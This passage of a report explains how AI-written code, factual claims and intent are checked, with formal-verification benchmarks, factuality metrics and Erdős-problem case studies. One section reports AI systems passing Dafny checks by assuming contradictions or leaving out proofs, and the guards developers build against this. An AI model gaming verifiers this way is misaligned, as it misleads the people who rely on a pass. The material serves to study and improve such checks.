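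With both clauses in place, each list of numbers has exactly one correct result, but a program can use any method that produces it. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a sorting specification, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied and showed that dropping any one of them would allow unwanted behaviour.

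Experts can miss such a gap. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. An automated method found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them. The repaired specification says that an item is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The clinic's rule also needs "if and only if", because a specification requiring only that every listed patient be overdue would accept an empty call list.

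### What a pass depends on

A program passes a conformance check when a checker accepts a proof that the program meets its specification. How much this establishes depends on the checker, the proof's assumptions, and the content of the specification.

The checker has to be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. In Lean, a core program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof. Dafny users also have to trust the automatic solver. Neither tool checks the machine that will run the program. Hoare pointed out that a proof applies only if the programming language's implementation obeys the axioms the proof uses. He gave three conventions for handling a number that grows too large: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the maximum, or it wraps round to zero. A proof that relies on one convention may fail on a machine that follows another.

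When a program is translated into another language before it is verified, the translation must also be trusted. EasyProver's hardest test consists of Rust programs that other software has translated into Lean, and the proofs are about the Lean versions. Ganguly and colleagues relied on tests to check that these behave like the originals. They ran both versions on the same inputs and kept only the programs whose outputs matched, 2,045 of the 2,356 problems they attempted.

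A proof can also contain assumptions that nobody has proved. Dafny's "assume" command makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a programmer who assumes a false statement can "prove" any postcondition, because anything follows from a contradiction.

AI systems do use such shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues found that Dafny accepted 55.8% of the solutions from Google's model Gemini 3 Flash, but only 40.3% also passed a review by another language model. Some of the rejected solutions assumed a contradiction or left out a proof. Others met the formal specification but used a simpler algorithm than the task description asked for, so the 15.5-point gap overstates how often the model bypassed the proof.

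Developers of AI provers now guard against this. Breen and colleagues reject any file that weakens the original specification, assumes facts without proof, or turns off verification for part of the program. EasyProver can change only the proof, not the statement it is proving. A separate tool then rebuilds the file and checks that it uses only permitted axioms.

Even a sound proof without hidden assumptions may establish very little. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it, so every program conforms. If every possible result satisfies the postcondition, every program that stops conforms. If no result satisfies the postcondition, no program can conform unless the precondition excludes every input. Two specifications that no result can satisfy are logically equivalent. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that a benchmark that grades specifications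 by proving them equivalent to a reference accepts such pairs.

Li and colleagues screen for weak specifications, which rule out too little. They change a working program so that it behaves differently, run it, and see whether the specification rejects its outputs. The specifications in their final benchmark rejected 98.6% of these changes. An intent check is still needed to determine whether a specification matches what the requester wanted.

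### Accepted programs with no postcondition

Reports on AI-written verified code often give one figure, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure conflates three properties, which they call surfaces:

- Surface A is acceptance by the verifier.
- Surface B is a link between the proof and the specification. In their test for it, at least one postcondition must mention a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or a function from a separate specification file.
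- Surface C is agreement between the specification and the informal requirement.

They illustrate the difference with a program meant to return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification file defines a suitable predicate, MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition. Dafny accepts the program, which passes on surface A but fails on surface B. Now suppose the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect, but the predicate requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes on A and B but fails on C.

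In the first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten samples for each problem in three sets of short programming problems, and searched every accepted sample for postconditions.

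| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had shown, for example, that the program was well formed and would terminate, but it had not proved any general statement about the result.

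The likely reason is the example in the method's prompt, which pairs a program that has no postcondition with a few sample calls and their expected results. During verification, Dafny assumes the calls return those results, and it checks this only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the misleading figure to the metric rather than a defect in the method. The programs were mostly good, but the evidence for this comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passed, and little of it comes from the 99.1% acceptance rate.

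The 1.9% figure needs more careful interpretation. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference to the specification file does not by itself show that a specification is empty. A meaningful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result equals 2 × x", fails their test, while a named predicate that is always true passes. This caveat does not affect the 94.7%, because those samples have no postcondition of either kind. The experiment used one model and one style of prompt, so neither figure is an estimate for verified AI code in general.

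The second experiment used the researchers' own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the surface B test. VCG writes the specification, program and proof in Dafny and translates the result into Rust. The researchers counted a sample as fully verified only if every component passed, and then ran hidden tests on it.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
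| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified samples that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If the proofs are sound, these failures must have other causes. The specification may have been too weak or wrong, or there may have been errors in the translation into Rust, the code connecting the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed.

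A further check on the VeriContest samples tests the specifications more directly, by turning each postcondition into a runnable condition and checking whether that condition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Of the 1,316 samples that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed this check and a comparison of their preconditions with the benchmark's. The system often wrote a working program and proved it against a specification that did not match the benchmark's requirements.

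Breen and colleagues saw a different pattern when they gave their system specifications they had already reviewed. The system verified 127 of 200 easy and medium competition problems in Dafny. When they translated those programs into Python and ran the competition's tests, 38 passed and the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None gave a wrong answer, although a program that runs out of time may not reach every test. The specifications did not limit running time, and the system sometimes chose slow algorithms that were easier to verify. The translation into Python also slowed the programs.

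### How often AI systems produce verified programs

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. The models collectively solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, while the best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from other languages.

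Success rates rose quickly over the following year. The nine models had together solved 25.4% of the 189 Lean tasks in a benchmark called Verina. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 77.2% with their method, which plans the program and the proof together before writing either, and 72.0% without it. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from larger budgets, as each task could use up to $30 and three hours.

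By October 2026, EasyProver, running on Anthropic's model Fable 5, had resolved all 189 Verina tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. This was an easier job than the one Li and colleagues set, because EasyProver was given a fixed statement to prove or refute and did not have to write the program.

Counting refutations makes sense because benchmarks contain mistakes. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems, and found that 80 had arguably wrong reference specifications. CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. The benchmark asks a system to write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, and then write and verify a program. Only one problem was solved in the original evaluation, while AI agents in the audit solved up to 59. Without the requirement to match the reference, the agents solved up to 96.2% of the problems whose premises the auditors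 considered sound.

Rates are lower when a system has to produce the specification, code and proof for a Rust program. *VeriContest* (May 2026) reported results for ten models on about a thousand competition problems. The strongest model wrote correct ordinary code for 97.51% of them, but it produced acceptable specifications for only 57.16% and proofs for 13.82%. It got from an English description to a verified program for 6.76%. VCG later reached 7.79% on the LeetCode problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) calls code generation on this benchmark almost solved and proof generation the bottleneck.

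Larger programs are harder too. Li and colleagues built tasks from 108 real software libraries, in which several functions have to work together. One specification requires that after a user stores a setting with one function, another function returns it unchanged. Their best result, with Claude Opus 4.7, was 22.2%.

Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test for EasyProver from translated Rust programs, where proofs have to cover number limits, loops and possible crashes. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, but only 31.0% of those that gave an explicit contract for the program.

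## Confirming that an output is factually true

The clinic needs a truth check to confirm the sentence that came with its program, "41 patients are overdue", because even a proof that the program meets its specification does not show that the sentence is true.

Only assertions can pass or fail this check. A program, a plan, a poem or an instruction such as "phone the oldest patients first" is neither true nor false, but a checker can test claims made in or about it. A comment in a program's code might state that the program skips patients who have died. A plan to phone all 41 patients in one afternoon assumes that a call takes about five minutes. A poem might date the Battle of Hastings to 1067 instead of 1066.

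### Truth, support, answer keys and agreement

Mrs Lund is the patient mentioned earlier whose check-up last month nobody entered in the clinic's file. If the AI service writes, "Mrs Lund's last check-up was 14 months ago," the sentence is false, but the file supports it because the last check-up recorded there was 14 months ago. If the clinic had used the file to prepare an answer key for testing the service, the sentence would also match the key. Three AI models asked to judge the sentence against the file would probably all accept it. People report all three kinds of result as "factual accuracy", although a false sentence can pass all three checks.

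Researchers usually define support relative to a chosen source. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) treats a claim as supported by a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search if at least one passage in the source undebatably supports it, even if other passages contradict it. One of the paper's test sets consists of 100 claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages. The researchers assume that these claims are true, and the test set's answer key rests on that assumption.

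Checkers rely on these substitutes because they can compare a sentence with the world only through evidence. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on fact-checking, cites an ethnography which found that American fact-checkers reconcile claims with a web of accepted sources. Even a receptionist who phones Mrs Lund relies on a source, Mrs Lund's memory. The call is still better evidence than the file, because her answer probably depends on whether she had a check-up last month, while the file would show the old date either way. For the same reason, agreement between three judges who all read the file adds almost nothing to one careful reading.

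### Splitting a text into single claims

A long text usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. The standard method is to split the text and check the pieces:

1. A language model divides the text into single claims that make sense on their own. "She retired that year" might become "Ana Ruiz retired in 2019".
2. A search program retrieves evidence from the chosen source.
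3. A judge, usually another language model, labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.
4. A formula combines the labels into a score.

Suppose a text contains ten claims. The judge finds that the source supports seven and refutes one, and finds no evidence either way for the other two. With S, R and U standing for the numbers of supported, refuted and undecided claims, there are two common formulas:

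- S / (S + R + U) = 7/10, or 70%
- S / (S + R) = 7/8, or 87.5%

The first formula counts claims left undecided for lack of evidence as failures, and the second leaves them out. Researchers call both "precision". Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the name for the first, while Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, use it for the second and call the first the "true rate". If every label is correct and the source is right, between 70% and 90% of the claims are true, depending on the two undecided ones. Some checkers are stricter and fail a whole text for a single unsupported claim, so this text would fail.

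The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared splitters on the same collections of AI-written text. One produced 22.92 claims per item on average, their own produced 8.14, and a third produced 1.66. If a splitter breaks a false sentence into five claims and a true one into two, the false sentence has more influence on the score.

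Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose part of its meaning. For example, "The clinic closed because of the flood" could become "the clinic closed" and "there was a flood", which may both be true even if the clinic closed for lack of money. Magomere and colleagues therefore have their splitter identify causes, negations, attributions and similar relations before it writes the claims.

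A text can get high precision by making very few claims, so some researchers also measure recall at K, which is S/K with a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims they want a text to contain. They combine precision P and recall R into F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Using the first formula for precision, the ten-claim text scores 0.70 with K = 10 but only 0.47 with K = 20. The right K depends on how much detail the reader needs, not on whether the claims are true.

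### False and unverifiable claims in LLMpedia

A study by Saeed and Razniewski shows how much the undecided claims can matter. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and using suitable links in each article as subjects for new ones. For a random sample of 1,000 articles, another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with Wikipedia. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so the generated article could not influence the results.

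Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the model's claims and refuted 1.2%, and the other 30.5% were unverifiable. Excluding unverifiable claims, precision was 97.1%. (The overall percentages would give a slightly different figure because the researchers averaged the scores article by article.) Both the 97.1% precision and the 68.4% support rate are accurate, so an advertisement could cite the first and a critic the second.

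The share of unverifiable claims rose as the model moved further from its first article:

| Links from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ten articles) | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover all of the model's knowledge. The table is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish it. A judge can refute a claim only if the source contradicts it, and a short article about an obscure person is less likely to contradict an invented detail. The refuted share could therefore stay near 1% even if the model invented more and more details. For the random sample, we can infer only that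 between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims were true, assuming that the labels and Wikipedia were right.

The researchers also looked at subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, using 133 selected websites such as encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. They found usable evidence for 311 of 433 subjects. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%, leaving the same uncertainty about the rest.

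"Refuted" was the least reliable of the judge's labels. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts against Wikipedia, 33 for each label, and labeled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The judge had apparently treated some gaps in the evidence as contradictions.

### The four parts of the FACTS benchmark

Google's FACTS benchmark combines four kinds of factuality test into one score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes each kind and reports results for 15 models.

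| Part | Task | What counts as accurate | Items | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the answer addresses the request | 1,719 | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | The answer covers the essential facts on a human-written list and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge | 1,522 | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
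| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | The answer matches a key confirmed in Wikipedia | 2,104 | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Search | Answer a hard question using web search | The answer matches a key | 1,884 | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The overall FACTS score is the average of the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, but this does not mean that about 69% of its statements are true. The designers chose difficult questions. For Parametric, they kept only those that five openly available models had all failed to answer from memory. The average also combines scores for whether a document supports a response with scores for whether a response matches an answer key, and AI judges decide both.

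A model can improve at stating facts correctly while getting worse at keeping to a supplied document. Google DeepMind's announcement *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that errors fell by 55% on Search and 35% on Parametric between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, while the Grounding score dropped from 74.2% to 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on Search but only 36.2% on Grounding. A statement that is true but missing from the document lowers a model's Grounding score, so a model with a low score may still be making true statements.

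To make the answer keys reliable, three human raters checked each question and answer. For Search, all three also had to confirm that no other answer was correct and that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. For Parametric, raters marked an answer inaccurate if online sources disagreed about it. These rules make a match with the key stronger evidence that an output is true, but they also remove disputed and fast-changing facts, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle such questions.

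Unanswered questions raise the same problem as undecided claims. On Parametric, o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Someone who can look up the missing answers may prefer GPT-5 because it made fewer false statements.

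*AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both Search, with 85.56%, and Parametric, with 78.93%, as of 25 March 2026. The top Multimodal score among 21 models was still Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46.86%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a different test of knowledge and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. This score isn't comparable with the FACTS percentages.

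### An intent check inside a factuality score

Grounding also tests whether an answer is useful to the user. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user supplies a company's financial report and asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this reply, but the reply gives no reasons. The benchmark classes such an answer as "ineligible" and counts it as inaccurate. Without this rule, a model could get a high score by giving short, vague answers.

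In the original version of the test, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced a year earlier, a "quality judge" first checked whether the response addressed the request, and a "grounding judge" then compared it with the document. Cheng and colleagues describe the opposite order for the new version. The order doesn't affect the final score because a response has to pass both checks.

The rule is sensible, but it means a response can lose marks for "factuality" without containing a false or unsupported statement. Cheng and colleagues also define an unadjusted score that leaves out eligibility, which is better for a reader who only wants to know whether the claims match the document.

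### How reliable automatic factuality scores are

Cheng and colleagues tested possible Grounding judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. They published percentages, from which one can work out the number of each kind of error:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original instructions | 58 | 3 |
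| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the new instructions | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5, with the new instructions | 22 | 69 |

The original version of Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro as one of its judges, and the new version uses the other two. The new judges catch many more ungrounded responses but also reject many more grounded ones. Their overall accuracy on this set was 76% and 72%, below the 79% that a judge could get by passing everything. Such a judge would be useless, which is a reason to distrust overall accuracy when most responses are good. But one of the new judges still passes about a third of ungrounded responses and the other about half, so a pass from either is fairly weak evidence about any single response.

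*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of these metrics. It compares five published training methods meant to make language models more factual, applying each to the same small model. For long answers, it uses VeriScore, a metric that splits a text into claims and checks each against ten web search results. The original model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, so checking one biography involved about 276 search results.

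None of the methods produced a substantial improvement. Choices about how to calculate the score often made a bigger difference than the training:

| Change to the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use the person's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search | Precision on biographies fell by about 20 points |
| Count only claims that are relevant to the request | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions |
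| Change K in the recall formula | F1 shifted by more than 0.1 for identical texts |
| Leave out responses that contain no claims, instead of scoring them as zero | One model's precision rose from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a different judge for short answers | Up to a third of the labels on one question set changed |

The first two rows apply to the models that gave long answers. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

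LLMpedia shows a similar effect from the choice of evidence. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write articles on the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims, and the selected websites supported 76.3%. Most of the difference was in how many claims the judge could decide, so precision hardly changed (98.6% and 98.8%).

The relevance filter in Amatya and colleagues' study works partly as an intent check. Without it, a model can raise its score by adding true statements that nobody asked for. One of the five methods rewards supported claims and gives relevance little weight, and 36% of the biographies written by the resulting model contained supported but irrelevant claims. In a human audit, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the falls in precision in the table are probably too large.

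The same audit covered VeriScore's main labels. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two reviewers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates applied to a text with seven accepted and three rejected claims, about 7.8 of the ten would have support, so the score of 70% would be somewhat too low.

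This makes an accepted claim fairly trustworthy as a report on the evidence, while a rejected claim should be checked again. But the reviewers also judged claims by evidence, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. The 97% is therefore how often a finding of support was correct, and some accepted claims may repeat errors in the web pages. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard even for support.

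Readers could correct some of these errors if they knew what each verdict was based on. Kekatos and colleagues write that automated fact-checkers generally don't show, in a form that can be checked separately, which document determined the verdict or what would have changed it. The professional code for human fact-checkers requires them to give sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. But human verdicts are still hard to compare because organisations use different scales. One has six levels of truth, and another has five, the last of which is "uncheckable".

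### False sources, forecasts and slow evidence

A faithful summary of a false source passes a support check, but it passes a truth check only if it attributes the false claim to the source. If the clinic's file has the wrong date, "According to the clinic's file, Mrs Lund's last check-up was 14 months ago" is true, but "Mrs Lund's last check-up was 14 months ago" is false. A splitter that drops the attribution therefore changes the claim that the judge checks, and a judge that has only the file will accept both versions. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the file. This is harder when the source is deliberately false, and Kekatos and colleagues report that people can manipulate fact-verification systems by planting evidence.

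A forecast can't be confirmed when it is made. Suppose the service writes in January, "At least 30 of the 41 patients will book a check-up by the end of March." A checker can examine the reasons for the forecast, such as how many patients booked after last year's calls, but nobody can know whether it is true until 30 patients have booked or March is over. If a search finds an article with the same prediction, a careless judge might label the forecast "supported", even though the article's prediction is also unconfirmed.

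If the service gives the forecast a probability of 70%, people can't tell even from the outcome whether that number was right, because a 70% forecast allows for either result. They can, however, score many forecasts together. The Brier score, which Magomere and colleagues use to train their splitter, is (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 gets 0.09 if the patients book and 0.49 if they don't. The average over many forecasts is evidence of how good the forecaster is. It gives people a reason to trust or distrust the next forecast but does not confirm it.

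Other claims may already be true, but the evidence for them takes years to collect. Suppose the service drafts a leaflet for the clinic that includes the sentence "Yearly check-ups reduce deaths from heart disease over ten years." If no long-term study exists, the correct label is "insufficient evidence". A formula that counts missing evidence as failure will penalise the leaflet as heavily as if the claim were false. Researchers could measure patients' blood pressure after six months instead, but that would test a different claim. To conclude that check-ups reduce deaths, they would need to assume that lower blood pressure leads to fewer deaths in these patients.

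A verdict on such a claim needs a date, because new evidence can change it. Saeed and Razniewski ran their study between January and March 2026 and note that claims they could not verify then may become verifiable or refutable later. Human fact-checkers have policies for correcting published verdicts, but among the 121 works that Kekatos and colleagues classified, none formally specified how an automated system should correct its verdicts.

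## Confirming that an output serves what the requester wanted

Suppose the clinic's program ran without error, a proof shows that it follows the 365-day rule, and all 41 people on its list last had a check-up more than a year ago. The receptionist may still be unable to use the list. An intent check compares the list with what the manager wanted, which could mean the manager's words, what the manager meant by them, or the reason for asking.

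| | In the clinic's case | A list that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | The words "List the patients who are overdue for a yearly check-up" | It leaves out an overdue patient |
| Meaning | Overdue patients who are alive, still registered with the clinic and not already booked in | It includes people who have died |
| Purpose | Getting overdue patients examined | It gives record numbers but no phone numbers |

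The manager left out the conditions in the second row because any receptionist would take them for granted. A list can also match exactly what the manager meant and still not serve its purpose, since the manager may not have thought about what the receptionist needs to make the calls.

Approval is the manager's decision to accept the output, and it can be mistaken. The manager might glance at the list, recognise a few names and accept it without noticing that three of the people have died. The manager might also reject a good list because 41 seems too many. So approval is evidence that an output serves its purpose, but its strength depends on what the manager looked at.

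The evidence for some rows also takes more work to get than for others. Anyone can read the literal request. To learn the meaning, a checker has to ask the manager or know how clinics use the word "overdue". The purpose may be impossible to test until the receptionist starts calling. Getting approval takes only a few seconds, so checkers may be tempted to substitute it for the rest.

### Correct answers to unintended problems

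In mathematics, experts can confirm that an answer is correct and still find that it answers a question nobody meant to ask. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, an AI research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

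Aletheia's checker, which reviews its arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians graded them and could not give a clear verdict on 12, some of which answered open-ended questions. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

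Most of the 50 misses came from notation and definitions. The website explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given them to Aletheia, which often chose a different valid meaning for a technical term. For example, "convolution" is a way of combining two functions f and g. At 6, additive convolution sums f(a)g(b) over pairs that add to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A correct proof about one may be irrelevant to a question about the other. The researchers could have prevented many of these misses by including the website's definitions in the request.

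That fix would not have prevented other misses, because the written problem was itself wrong. Sometimes the website, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition or copied something incorrectly, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as written, which was not trivial and which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. After consulting outside experts, the researchers discovered that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

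The final stage of the project, when the team checked whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it, was the longest and most arduous. Before that stage, the team had counted substantially more than 13 meaningful solutions. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification would not have helped, since an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended question.

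All 700 problems were supposedly unsolved, so the well-stated ones were often hard, while a missing condition could make a problem trivial. An AI system that can solve only easy problems will therefore solve a disproportionate number of misstated ones, so these figures don't mean that AI systems misunderstand four requests out of five. A more capable system should solve more of the well-stated problems, and the share of its correct answers that address the intended problem should rise even if it is no better at interpreting the wording.

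### Erdős problems 124 and 728

A formal proof can settle a question Erdős asked and still leave doubt about what he meant. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement.

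Bloom replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős included in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper he wrote with three other mathematicians, and the proof appears to leave it open. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have been thinking of the harder version and miswritten it in the collections, but Erdős is dead and cannot confirm this. The Lean statement also contained an assumption that its writers had not intended. Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the Google DeepMind collection that the statement came from.

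Problem 728 had a clearer outcome. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague, and that Aristotle's first proof, announced on 4 January 2026, settled one version of the problem, but nobody knew whether Erdős had meant that one. Two days later, Aristotle produced a formal proof based on a further answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and mathematicians then regarded the problem as fully resolved.

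### Translating a specification back into English

In these cases, people had to read the statement and compare it with what Erdős had in mind. AI models can do part of this work by comparing a formal specification with the written request, which is the agreement that Vempaty and colleagues call surface C. In October 2026, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, presented a tool that does this in two steps:

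1. One model reads the specification, without seeing the request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
2. A second model, the judge, reads this description and the request, decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names any difference it finds.

One request in their tests asks for a program that removes the first element of an array. The Dafny specification instead requires the result to contain the elements from the first up to, but not including, the last. Given 4, 7, 9, a program that meets the specification returns 4, 7 instead of the requested 7, 9. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge detected that the program would remove the wrong element.

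The tool hides the request from the first model because seeing it could bias how that model reads the specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" may interpret the specification as a description of sorting and miss that an empty list would satisfy it. When Amster and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the first model the request, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

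Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a request and a specification, in Dafny and three proof assistants (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). In 1,380 pairs, the specification does not match the request, usually because the researchers or the makers of an earlier benchmark deliberately altered one of them. All 182 mismatched pairs in Dafny still pass verification. A judge could score well just by noticing which specifications had been edited, so the researchers also made 1,029 edits that the judge should accept because they leave the meaning unchanged, such as adding a double negation.

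Each score in the table is the average of the share of matching pairs the judge accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
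| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because claimcheck's judge gets the same list. Most of the remaining gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points comes from fewer false rejections. In Lean, claimcheck wrongly rejected about 13% of matching pairs, versus about 30% for the single model with the list, but it accepted 11.6% of mismatched pairs, versus 4.1%. Someone mainly worried about accepting a wrong specification would therefore do better with the single model in Lean. In Dafny, claimcheck made fewer errors of both kinds.

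A stronger judge may not need the extra step. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it saw only the two texts. With the list, it came within a point of the two-step method in every language. But that comparison used the weaker variant of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the specification, so the fully blind version might still help a strong judge.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the Isabelle and Rocq parts of the benchmark, most of the mismatched specifications are negations of the original, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. They also cite a study of the Mathesis system. The study used Lean statements that AI models had written and people had labelled, and translating these back into English did worse than comparing the texts directly (F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.85). It used an older model, DeepSeek-V3,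 for every step, but the errors in its statements were more like those a user would meet.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that the specification matches the written request. For Erdős problem 75, a faithful specification would have matched the website's text, including Erdős's mistake. If the clinic's manager writes "overdue" and the specification covers everyone whose last visit was over a year ago, the judge may reasonably accept the specification without knowing that the manager wanted to exclude people who have already booked.

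### Requests with more than one reasonable reading

The text of a request can have more than one meaning. Sosso and colleagues audited the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark and found 80 arguably wrong. Another 13 were sound, but their English descriptions allowed another defensible reading. A system that chose the other reading failed because its specification did not match the reference.

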